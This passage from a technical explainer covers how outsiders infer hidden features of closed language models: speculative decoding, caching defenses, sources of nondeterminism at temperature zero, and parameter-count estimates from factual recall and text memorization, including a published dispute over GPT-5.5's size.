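| GPT-4 Turbo preview, from the winter of 2023–24 | Easy answers 10% faster |
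| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | Easy answers twice as fast |

OpenAI had evidently started to use a method that depends on the difficulty of the text, but the researchers did not claim to know which one. They listed as possibilities speculative decoding, methods in which the large model drafts several tokens itself, and a method that skips layers for easy tokens.

When GPT-3.5 listed the numbers from 1 to 50, the timing between tokens changed at about the 50th token, to a delay followed by two very fast tokens. It did not change when the model listed random numbers. This burst suggests that the large model accepted several tokens at once. Skipping layers would make individual tokens faster but would not release them in groups, so some form of speculative decoding is the better explanation.

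Servers can also group tokens for network reasons, which complicates timing measurements. With Claude 3 Opus, several tokens sometimes arrived in one network packet, and the researchers could tell apart answers to two known prompts only 60% of the time. Each token was wrapped in about 150 bytes of formatting, so they could estimate the number of tokens in a packet from its size. Correcting the timings for this raised their accuracy to 100%.

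Packet sizes can reveal speculative decoding even without precise timing. In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) ran open models with four speculative decoding methods and recorded how many tokens each step produced. For one of the methods, the token-count patterns of repeated answers to the same prompt had a similarity of 0.9 to 1, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for different prompts. The correlation between packet size and number of tokens was 0.75.

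These experiments show that a customer can detect speculative decoding by comparing predictable and unpredictable answers, provided that the bursts depend on the content and not on a fixed packet size. However, the experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, and providers can change their methods at any time. When Carlini and Nasr tracked several models for a month, the timing patterns they had learned for GPT-3.5 suddenly stopped working, while those for Claude stayed reliable.

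### What developers do about it

Keeping a separate cache for each organization removes the risk between customers and loses few cache hits, because strangers rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. Both OpenAI and Anthropic now do this, and Anthropic also separates the workspaces within an organization on its own API. OpenAI lets a business separate its own users' caches with different keys, but this can be expensive when those users share long instructions. If ten users each send one request, the instructions cost a total of 2.15 times their normal input price with a shared cache and 12.5 times with ten separate caches, because OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for each write.

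Giving each account a separate cache doesn't hide a model's architecture, since a customer can send both the original prompt and the altered one from the same account. To prevent this, a provider would have to turn caching off or delay cache hits until they take as long as misses. With the delay, caching would still save the provider computing time, but customers would lose the speed.

Hiding the pattern of a streamed answer requires more overhead. Wei and colleagues tested how well several defenses kept an eavesdropper from identifying which of 50 prompts a user had sent.

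| Defense | Reduction in the eavesdropper's accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Combining the tokens from several steps | Up to 50% | No extra data, but text arrives in larger, less frequent pieces |
| Adding random padding to each packet | 70% | Up to 8.7 times as much data |
| Padding every packet to the same size | 98% | 230 times as much data |

Hiding the length of individual tokens is not enough, because the number of tokens in each packet still varies. Combining tokens into larger packets adds the least overhead, but combining too many loses much of the benefit of streaming.

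## Whether varying answers at temperature zero reveal a mixture of experts

The same prompt often gets different answers at temperature zero, even though the model should always pick its most probable token. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (2025) reports running five models through their APIs on eight tasks, ten times per task, with settings that should have made the answers repeatable. No model returned the same outputs every time, and accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs.

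In August 2023 Sherman Chann argued that GPT-4's answers varied at temperature zero because GPT-4 is a mixture of experts (MoE). If MoEs vary in a way that dense models don't, a customer could recognize an MoE by repeating a prompt, and would then know that an estimate of its active parameters understates its total size.

### Chann's counts

In his blog post *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE*, Chann reports sending the same prompt 30 times to each of six OpenAI models at temperature zero, and repeating this three times. The table gives the average number of distinct answers per 30 requests.

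| Model | Distinct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | about 4 |
| text-davinci-003 | 3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 2 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 1 |
| davinci | 1 |

The last two models got stuck repeating themselves, so their perfect consistency is weak evidence. A model in a loop is nearly certain of its next token, so a small disturbance can't change which token it picks.

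Chann found his explanation in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023), whose experiments are mainly on image models. The paper points out that when experts have limited capacity, tokens from different inputs compete for it. A request's output can therefore change when the other requests in its batch change, even though the same batch always gives the same outputs. The paper mentions this as a drawback that its own design avoids, but does not measure it.

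Chann started from the belief, common by then but never confirmed by OpenAI, that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, and used it to explain why its answers varied. Inferring the architecture from the variation requires assuming that nothing else makes answers vary as much. Chann's own counts cast some doubt on that assumption, because the text-davinci models also varied, though they were not suspected of being mixtures of experts. He allowed that other factors caused some of the randomness. The six models also wrote different texts, and a disturbance is more likely to change a text with more points where the top tokens are nearly tied.

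### How requests could compete for experts

In a mixture of experts, a router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the best k of them. If too many tokens pick the same expert, the chip holding it becomes a bottleneck. A common remedy gives every expert a fixed number of places. With T tokens in the batch, E experts and a multiplier c that sets how much slack to allow,

places per expert = c × k × T / E

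In a batch of eight tokens with four experts, one expert per token and no slack (c = 1), each expert has two places. Suppose the router scores expert B highest for a customer's token, but two tokens from other customers come earlier in the batch and fill both of B's places. The layer then passes the customer's token on without any contribution from B. If the customer sends the same prompt a minute later and only one earlier token is routed to B, B processes the customer's token. The layer's two outputs for that token differ by B's entire contribution, which can be far larger than a rounding error.

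*Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021) describes this queue as the default. The router goes through the batch in order and tries to assign every token to its highest-scoring expert before assigning any token to its second-highest. The paper's alternative processes tokens in descending order of their highest score. A token's place in the queue still depends on the other tokens in the batch, but on their scores instead of their positions.

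It is less clear that companies serve models this way. Capacity limits help during training, when developers want every expert to receive its share of the data. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that production routers commonly use top-k selection, capacity dropping or local balancing, but it doesn't distinguish training from serving. *Selective Sinkhorn Routing for Improved Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2025) argues that a model in use should route on the input alone. Its proof considers a single input, which balancing would send equally to all experts, defeating the purpose of having specialists. A busy server handles many inputs together, so the proof doesn't show that balancing is impossible there, only that it works against what the router learned.

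A newer reason to let requests influence each other is speed. A server has to read from memory every expert that any token in the batch needs. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) proposes a router that reduces the number of experts read. Each token always gets its few highest-scoring experts, but its remaining experts depend on the other requests in the batch. A provider that adopted this router would bring back something like the effect Chann described, even without capacity limits.

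### How rounding changes an answer

The rival explanation applies to any model. Computers keep a fixed number of significant digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, if a chip keeps three digits and a = 12.3, b = 0.04 and c = 0.04, then (a + b) + c gives 12.3, while a + (b + c) gives 12.4.

(a + b) + c: 12.3 + 0.04 = 12.34, rounded to 12.3; then 12.3 + 0.04 = 12.34, rounded to 12.3

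a + (b + c): 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08; then 12.3 + 0.08 = 12.38, rounded to 12.4

Real chips keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

Many people blamed the variation on this rounding combined with the parallel design of GPUs, whose cores may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab shows that the finishing order isn't the cause. It repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. The operations that a model needs to generate text add numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which core finishes first, so the server does the same arithmetic whenever it processes the same set of requests.

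The order of addition depends on how many requests the server processes together. With a large batch, each core can handle a complete sum for one request. With a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines their partial results. In the three-digit example, a single core that adds four terms of 0.04 to 12.3 one at a time gets 12.3, because each small term is lost in rounding. If a second core first adds the four small terms, it gets 0.16, and the combined total of 12.46 rounds to 12.5.

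If this total is the logit of one token and another token has a logit of 12.4, the other token has the higher logit with one core per sum but the lower one with the split sum. At temperature zero, this tiny difference changes which word the model picks, and because each later token depends on the text before it, everything after that word can differ too. An early reply in the OpenAI forum thread *A question on determinism* attributed the varying answers to tiny differences between the top two tokens, though it put those differences down to GPU arithmetic in general.

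Longer answers are more likely to change between runs. If each token has a 0.1% chance of flipping, a 128-token answer changes about 12% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 63% of the time. Counts of distinct answers are therefore comparable only between answers of similar length.

A customer can't see or control the number of other requests, so the answers seem to vary at random. LMSYS, a group involved in the serving program SGLang, also identifies changing batch size as the largest source of this variation, in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

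### A mixture of experts that repeats itself exactly

Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation on Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open mixture of experts with 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence about where Feynman was born. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The rounding explanation predicts this pattern of long agreement followed by a split where two continuations are both reasonable.

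The company then replaced the kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. The new kernels did nothing to stop requests from competing for experts, so competition can't have caused the earlier variation on this server. But the test used 1,000 copies of one prompt, a much more uniform load than a public API receives.

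Making answers repeatable slows the model down. On the much smaller dense model Qwen3-8B, one GPU answered 1,000 requests of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the new kernels, and 42 seconds, or 1.6 times as long as the ordinary software, with an improved attention kernel. Thinking Machines Lab had not optimized the code heavily, and it did not report the slowdown for the large MoE. A provider that charges by the token has an obvious reason to avoid this slowdown, so most will probably go on returning varying answers whatever the architecture.

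### Dense models vary too

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, compared how much the batch affects the outputs of dense models and MoEs. Verma ran a fixed prompt alone, among 8, 32 and 128 copies of itself, and among 128 mixed requests, always choosing the most probable token. In the first trial, the dense Qwen3-8B gave two distinct answers, which diverged at token 58, and the MoE Qwen3-30B-A3B gave four, which diverged at token 13. This seemed to support Chann, but the pattern did not repeat in five further rounds, shown in the table.

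| Model | Type | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | MoE | 3.8 on average |

The MoEs varied at least as much as the dense models. But the 14-billion-parameter dense model tied with one of the MoEs, so no threshold on this count separates the two types. Verma also warns that the models differ in size, family and serving code, which makes the comparison a poor test of architecture alone.

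An MoE could well be more sensitive to rounding even without competition between requests. If the router scores two experts almost equally for a token, a tiny numerical change can send the token to the other expert, which may give a quite different result. Verma considers this plausible but did not record which experts the tokens went to. This sensitivity might explain part of the gap between GPT-4 and the older models in Chann's counts. Part of the gap might also exist because GPT-4's writing contained more near-ties between possible next tokens.

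Other features of a server can disturb a dense model far more than this. Verma switched Qwen3-8B between two attention kernels, FlashAttention and FlashInfer, and the text changed on 52% to 55% of 256 math problems. Rerunning it with the same kernel changed fewer than 1% of the answers. The same switch changed the text on 39% of problems for Llama-3.1-8B and 43% for Mistral-7B, which are also dense. Reusing cached prompts changed Qwen3-8B's text on about 51.5% of prompts. A dense model could therefore look very unstable from outside if its provider runs it on two kinds of server, or only sometimes finds a prompt in its cache.

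### A small set of outputs

Finlayson and colleagues saw the variation directly in the logprobs when they measured gpt-3.5-turbo in early 2024. They treated OpenAI's API as randomly returning one of several slightly different outputs for each prompt, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware.

This got in the way of their measurements, since logprobs from different outputs can't go into one vector. They needed a label showing which output a reply came from, and used the gap between the logprobs of the two most probable tokens. Adding a bias to other tokens lowers both logprobs by the same amount, so the gap stays the same for a given output. Two of the five returned logprobs then serve as the label, leaving three for new tokens. Their estimate of the queries needed for one complete output follows from this, with an assumed four outputs and a vocabulary of 100,000:

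4 × 100,000 / 3 ≈ 133,000 queries

The number four comes from this cost estimate. The paper doesn't say how many outputs the researchers actually observed.

A small set of values fits rounding better than competition for experts. A provider uses a limited number of chip types and kernels, so the additions can happen in only so many orders. The outcome of competition depends on every other token in the batch, so a busy service should produce many different values. This is suggestive evidence about gpt-3.5-turbo but not much evidence about GPT-4. The published algorithm also sends single-token prompts, which would give competition few chances to affect the results.

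### What seed and system_fingerprint promised

OpenAI offered a partial remedy in November 2023, telling developers in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) that sending the same seed with each request would give "(mostly) consistent outputs". Each reply would also contain a system_fingerprint, a code that changed when OpenAI changed its systems in a way that might affect the answer. The feature was in beta and worked on two models, gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

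A seed fixes the random numbers that the system uses to draw tokens. At temperature zero there is no draw, so the seed has no effect. At higher temperatures it makes the draw repeatable only if the probabilities are also the same each time, and rounding or routing can change them. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warned customers that some variation was not unusual even when the seed matched and so did the fingerprint, which identified the system's configuration. It added that longer answers would generally be less consistent.

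Neither field has been reliable. A user in the forum thread *Lack of determinisim even with temp 0 and fixed seed* reported that the fingerprint was missing or broken on every model but one. In *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, users established that GPT-4.1 accepted a seed only through Chat Completions, the older of OpenAI's two main interfaces. OpenAI now marks the parameter as deprecated in Chat Completions, and a user who asked for an alternative in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* was advised to set top-p close to zero. That restricts the choice to the top token, but the top token can still change between runs.

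OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide still described both fields in June 2026. Cloudflare's sample replies from GPT-5.5, dated April 2026, include an empty fingerprint field, though Cloudflare's software might have removed the value. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (2026) notes that the API providers it used describe the seed only as best effort.

### A test that could separate the two causes

Counting distinct answers can't distinguish rounding from competition for experts. Comparing busy and quiet hours can't either, since both effects depend on how many requests the server is handling. Rounding depends on how many tokens the chip processes and how the software divides up the work. Competition also depends on which experts those tokens are routed to, and therefore on the content of the other requests.

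A customer could exploit this by repeatedly sending a test prompt together with, say, 100 companion requests. In half the rounds, the companions would be near-copies of the test prompt, which should crowd the same experts. In the other half, they would be unrelated texts with the same number of tokens. In each round, the customer would record the gap between the test prompt's top two logprobs, which Finlayson's team used as a label. The customer would then compare the two sets of gaps with the statistical test that Gu and colleagues applied to waiting times. Keeping the prompts under 1,024 tokens would avoid most providers' caches.

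| Observation | Rounding in a dense model | Competition for experts |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copies instead of unrelated companions | No difference | Logprobs shift |
| Many repeats of one prompt | A few values, close together | Many values, sometimes far apart |
| Busy instead of quiet hours | Mix of values may change | Mix of values may change |

A clear difference between the two kinds of companion would be good evidence of an MoE, because a dense model has no experts to overload. Finding no difference would not rule out an MoE. The Qwen server that Thinking Machines Lab made repeatable runs an MoE and would presumably show no difference. The companions might also be sent to other servers, or make up too small a share of a large batch to have an effect.

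Nobody appears to have published such a test on a closed model. Verma's experiment comes closest, because it included one batch of 128 identical prompts and one of 128 mixed prompts. In the first trial, the dense Qwen3-8B gave the same answer in both batches. For the MoEs, Verma reports only the total number of distinct answers, which doesn't show whether the content of the batch made a difference. Running the companion test on an open MoE, once with capacity limits and once without, would show how large an effect to expect.

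On OpenAI's API, customers can still run the test on models that return logprobs when reasoning is off, such as GPT-6 Sol. On GPT-6 Astra, they would have to compare ordinary sampled answers, which are deliberately random, and that randomness would probably hide any shift this small.

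## Estimating size from what a model has memorized

A model's memory for obscure facts may be a better guide to its total parameter count than its speed, price or inconsistent answers. A model that knows the founding year of a small town in Maine must store that year in its weights, and a model with fewer weights has room for fewer such facts. In the spring of 2026, two researchers used this idea to estimate the sizes of closed models. Both methods use ordinary text replies, so the restrictions on logprobs don't affect them.

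### Why facts take up space

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) separates facts from skills. A model that has learned to add doesn't need to store every possible sum. But a model can't work out by reasoning that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, so it can only guess the year if it hasn't stored it.

The storage a fact needs depends on how many answers are possible. If a founding year could be any of about 500 years, picking out the right one takes log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits, however well the developer designs or trains the model. A model that recalls F such facts therefore needs at least this many parameters:

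N ≥ 9F / c

Here c is the number of bits of factual knowledge that one parameter can hold. Li takes its value from other researchers' experiments. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and a co-author measured about 2 bits using made-up facts, and John Morris and others later estimated about 3.6. At these rates, storing a billion founding years would take 2.5 to 4.5 billion parameters.

Nobody can apply this formula directly, because it requires a count of everything the model knows. Li instead asks questions of increasing obscurity and compares the model's score with those of open models. Obscure facts appear less often in the training text, and larger models remember more of them. Li argues that each tenfold increase in size should add about the same number of points to the score. Kandpal and others had earlier found this pattern in the BLOOM family of open models, with an R² of 0.98.

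The comparison with open models turns a strict lower limit into a calibrated estimate, which can be too high as well as too low.

### Why ordinary benchmark scores stopped working

Estimating size from benchmark scores, as Gao did in 2021, works only if models of the same size have about the same skill regardless of when they were built. According to a proposed "Densing Law", skill per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. At the Densing Law's rate, a curve fitted to today's open models would overestimate the size of a closed model released a year later by a factor of 2^(12/3.5) ≈ 11.

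Li compared developers' published scores on four benchmarks with scores on the new test. The last column shows how much scores rose each month among models of the same size.

| Test | Open models | R² of score against size | R² of Li's test on the same models | Monthly rise at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 points |
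| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 points |
| Li's test | 93 | 0.91 | n/a | 0.09 points |

Scores on the science test rise by about 24 points a year even when models don't get larger, while scores on SimpleQA, which tests only facts, barely change. This fits the storage argument, but the evidence comes from only ten models.

In a separate fit to 100 open models with known release dates, scores on Li's test rose by 0.13 points a month at fixed size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. A year of drift would inflate size estimates by a factor of about 1.3 at the central rate and about 1.8 at the upper limit. The calibration may therefore become less accurate over time, but far more slowly than one based on reasoning tests.

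### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, mostly easy ones. Another 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 are about computer scientists. Li added the remaining 97 by hand or from earlier work. The questions about scientists require the person's research area and one paper, system, institution or co-author, so guessing only the area correctly earns half a point.

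Six "landmark" models determine the tiers. A question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and Li drops questions that a smaller landmark gets right but a larger one gets wrong. The last column shows how many points open models gain in each tier when their size increases tenfold.

| Tier | Landmark model | Example question | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
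| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | The capital of Norway | 7.2 |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | The composer of the Enigma Variations | 14.4 |
| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | The founding year of Hunan Normal University | 27.5 |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | The founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 29.7 |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | The founding year of Eliot, Maine | 22.4 |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size unpublished | The founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 7.7 |
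| 7 | None | The country where Tadekho Hill is located | 2.2 |

The tiers reflect the particular strengths and gaps of the landmark models used to define them. Tier 3 includes the year of the Battle of Hastings, which by Li's rule means that the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model got it wrong. Tier 6 consists of questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered correctly, so Li leaves the Gemini 3 family out of the main estimates.

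Another model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, grades the answers. In the current version of the test, a correct answer earns one point, and wrong answers and refusals earn nothing. The overall accuracy A is the average of the seven tier scores. Li fitted a straight line to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. With N in billions of parameters,

A = 0.159 × log₁₀ N + 0.242

Solving for N gives the size estimate:

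N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so the exponent is 0.584 / 0.159 ≈ 3.67, and the estimate is about 4,700 billion parameters, or 4.7 trillion.

The line explains 91% of the variation in accuracy. Li also estimated the size of each open model from a line fitted to the other 92. The typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, a range of about a factor of ten.

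Some of the errors were much larger. The line put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at about 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout at 18 billion instead of 109 billion. The method's estimates can therefore be far too high, although Li often calls them lower limits.

### Why recall follows total parameters

Different questions can draw on facts stored in different experts, so an MoE's recall should depend on its total parameters. Li's data support this. Among 41 open MoEs, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 41% for active parameters. The MoEs scored 2 to 4 points higher than dense models of the same total size.

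The difference between 67% and 41% exaggerates the contrast between total and active parameters. Most of the MoEs have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, a range too narrow for active parameters to explain much. In the first version of the paper, the typical size error was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones. A better reason to prefer total parameters is that an MoE with about 600 billion parameters scores like a dense model of that size, even though only 37 billion of them may be active.

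Fitting the line to MoEs alone would raise the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.7 to 5.5 trillion parameters. Li kept the combined line because the MoE line was no better at estimating the sizes of open MoEs.

### How much one accuracy point matters

Because accuracy grows with the logarithm of model size, small differences in accuracy become large differences in estimated size. One extra percentage point, or about 13 more correct answers, multiplies the estimate by 10^(0.01/0.159) ≈ 1.16. Ten extra points multiply it by about 4.3.

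Turning on reasoning can change a model's score substantially even though its weights stay the same. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which multiplies its estimated size by 12, but lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 11 points, which divides the estimate by almost five. The average change across 30 models was a gain of 2.3 points. Li's main table uses each model's higher score, which favors models with more than one setting.

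Estimates above a trillion parameters also depend on the line staying straight. The fit includes only two open models of about that size or larger, Kimi and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the larger has 1.6 trillion parameters. The slope of 15.9 points is the average of the seven gains in the tier table. Gemini 2.5 Pro already scores at least 95% in each of the first four tiers, so models that know more can improve mainly in the last three. If those tiers kept the gains seen in open models, the overall score would rise by only about 4.6 points for each tenfold increase in size.

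Li expects scores on the harder tiers to rise more steeply with model size as scores on the easier tiers approach their maximum, and there is some sign of this. GPT-5.5 scored 67% in tier 6, compared with 46% for DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning. But no open model is large enough to show how steeply scores rise at 5 trillion parameters.

### GPT-5.5 at 9.7, 1.5 and 4.7 trillion parameters

The first version of Li's paper, from April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the number spread quickly on Twitter. In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) reran the analysis and got about 1.5 trillion. Li then revised the original paper.

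| Analysis | Points for a wrong answer | Negative tier scores | Questions removed | GPT-5.5 estimate, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first version | −1 | Raised to zero | 0 | 9.7 trillion (3.2 to 29) |
| Benjamin and Lawrence | −1 | Kept | 131 | 1.5 trillion (0.26 to 8.3) |
| Li, revision | 0 | Cannot occur | 89 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) |

The largest disagreement was about scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, to discourage guessing. Suppose a small model gets 10 of a tier's 200 questions right, gets 150 wrong and declines the other 40. Its tier score is (10 − 150) / 200 = −0.7. According to Li's paper, negative scores were kept, but the code raised them to zero.

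This rule mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. Benjamin and Lawrence found that models with under a billion parameters scored about 0.05 with the rule and −0.39 without it, while models above 500 billion scored 0.57 and 0.51. Raising the small models' scores flattened the line from about 28 points per tenfold increase in size to 14.7, so the same lead over the open models translates into a much larger size estimate.

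Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 doubtful questions. Of the 345 questions about computer scientists, 86 used names that several established researchers share. Another 45 referred to places or institutions with common names, such as Cape Simpson, which could be in Greenland, Alaska or Antarctica. They also found some errors in the answer key. For example, it listed Dan Suciu's field as programming languages, although his most cited work is on databases.

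Their corrections made the method less precise. Without the zero floor, the R² fell from 0.917 to 0.815, and the prediction interval widened from a factor of 3.0 to 5.7 in either direction. Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, was estimated at 3.1 trillion in Li's first version and 0.68 trillion after the corrections. Benjamin and Lawrence therefore warned against treating 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's true size. They saw the gap between the two results as evidence that the method was unreliable.

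In a reply below *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, Li largely agreed and explained that AI agents had generated the paper, code and questions in about four days, without outside review. Estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters across ten combinations of scoring rule and calibration set. Li concluded that, for now, the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

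Li had chosen the scoring rule by how well it fitted the open models, but fit alone is not enough to choose a rule. Benjamin and Lawrence answered that a penalty of a quarter of a point fitted the open models even better, with an R² of 0.925, but gave sizes for closed models that seemed too low to them.

The revised paper drops the penalty, so no tier score can fall below zero. This gives researchers fewer ways to adjust the result, but it doesn't show that 4.7 trillion is right. With a one-point penalty, the revised data put GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters if tier scores are floored at zero and 1.5 trillion if they aren't. Li's reply had also listed 7.6 trillion without a penalty. Removing ambiguous questions moved the revised estimates by less than 5%, so most of the drop from 7.6 to 4.7 trillion must come from other changes, perhaps the different calibration set.

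Three of Li's findings held up in all of Benjamin and Lawrence's checks. Factual recall rises with the logarithm of model size, it hasn't improved over time at a fixed size, and it follows total parameters better than active ones. Benjamin and Lawrence objected to Li's claim that the lack of improvement over time disproves the Densing Law, because the law was never about factual recall.

The test may still become less accurate as developers change how they train models. One commenter expected it to underestimate future models, because developers gain little from teaching them very obscure facts. It could overestimate them if the published questions end up in training data, though Li says the same procedure can generate a fresh set in a few hours. About 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers concern computer scientists, so a model trained on more academic text may get a larger estimate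 than another model with the same number of parameters. Li has also used shared wrong answers to these questions as evidence that two models have a common ancestor.

### When a model declines to answer

The revised scoring treats "I don't know" as ignorance, which makes cautious models look small. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5% (an estimated 1.3 trillion parameters), Opus 4.7 scored 67.6% (538 billion) and Opus 4.8 scored 61.9% (236 billion). If these estimates were right, Anthropic would have cut the size of its flagship model by more than four-fifths in two releases.

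Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals. This is clearest in the cheaper Sonnet models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the tier 5 questions, and its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Their overall scores of 72.6% and 51.1% correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. A 22-fold reduction in size is much less likely than a change in how Anthropic trained the model to handle uncertainty.

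The wording of the questions may contribute, since those about scientists tell the model to say so if it doesn't know the person. Penalizing wrong answers raises the estimates for cautious models relative to those that guess. Deducting two points for each wrong answer raises the estimate for Opus 4.7 from 538 billion parameters to 1.5 trillion and lowers the estimate for GPT-4.1 from 2.2 trillion to 1.3 trillion. When GPT-4.1 doesn't answer a question in the hard tiers correctly, it gives a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time instead of declining.

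No penalty can show how a model would have answered the questions it refused. For Opus 4.8, 236 billion parameters is best read as a low estimate of unknown accuracy. The estimate's 90% interval of 74 to 753 billion doesn't account for a change in the refusal rate.

### Predicting the next word of famous books

Asking a model to guess every time avoids most refusals. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gives a model a few words from a famous text and asks for the next one. A typical fragment would be "be or not to be that is the", from *Hamlet*. One of the prompts tells the model to give its best guess if it is unsure.

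The test uses 37 texts, including *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. Nikolić chose famous texts because every developer's training data probably contains them many times, whereas coverage of obscure facts may vary. For each text, the test picks 100 random positions and takes fragments of 4, 8, 10, 12, 16 and 24 words at each one. It sends the model each fragment in five differently worded prompts and counts the answer as correct if any reply is right. With four obscure texts added, the test takes 100 × 6 × 5 × 41 = 123,000 queries per model.

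Accuracy on the obscure texts shows how well the model predicts text it has probably not memorized. Nikolić subtracts it from the accuracy on each famous text to get a second measurement. The 37 texts, six lengths and two measurements give each model an "accuracy profile" of 444 numbers.

Nikolić reduces the profile to one number with principal component analysis. Each model is a point in a space with 444 dimensions, and the analysis finds the direction along which the points are most spread out. A model's position along that direction is its index z. Nothing in this step uses the models' sizes, so z tracks size only if size is the main reason the profiles differ. A curve fitted to 19 open dense models, with 8 to 405 billion parameters, then converts the index into a size in billions:

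size = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

A model with z = 0 has about 41 billion parameters, and one with z = 2 has about 142 billion. The curve has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the rest, every estimate was within a factor of two.

This is better than Li's typical accuracy, but the sample is easier. Li's 93 models include tiny ones and mixture-of-experts models. Nikolić's 19 models include two Llama models with 70 billion parameters and two Hermes models with 405 billion, so when one of a pair is left out, a close relative remains in the calibration set. The set has no models between 124 and 405 billion parameters.

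A second test is meant to tell only which of two models is larger. For each text, it averages the difference in accuracy between the models over the six lengths. If neither model had an advantage, each text's difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences in different combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the real one.

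Suppose model X beats model Y on all five texts, by 4, 3, 5, 2 and 1 points. There are 2⁵ = 32 ways to assign plus or minus signs to these differences, and only the one with five plus signs reaches the real total of 15. The probability of this happening by chance is 1/32, or about 3%, which is below the 5% threshold. The test flips the sign for a whole text rather than for each measurement because, if a book appeared unusually often in a model's training data, the model will do well on it at every length.

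Across the 342 ordered pairs of the 19 dense models, the test was correct about 91% of the time when it classified the first model as larger, and it detected 87% of the pairs in which the first model was larger.

### From dense models to closed ones

Nikolić expected the curve to underestimate the size of MoEs, since they use only part of their weights for each word. The method therefore gives only a lower bound for them. The bound is half the size estimated from the curve, or the size of the largest dense model that the MoE significantly beats, whichever is greater.

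The table shows five of the 16 open MoEs on which Nikolić checked the bound. All figures are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Total | Active | Size from the curve | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 744 | 40 | 444 | 222 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 | 17 | 156 | 111 |
| ERNIE 4.5 300B-A47B | 300 | 47 | 89 | 44 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 | 22 | 90 | 104 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 80 | 3 | 51 | 35 |

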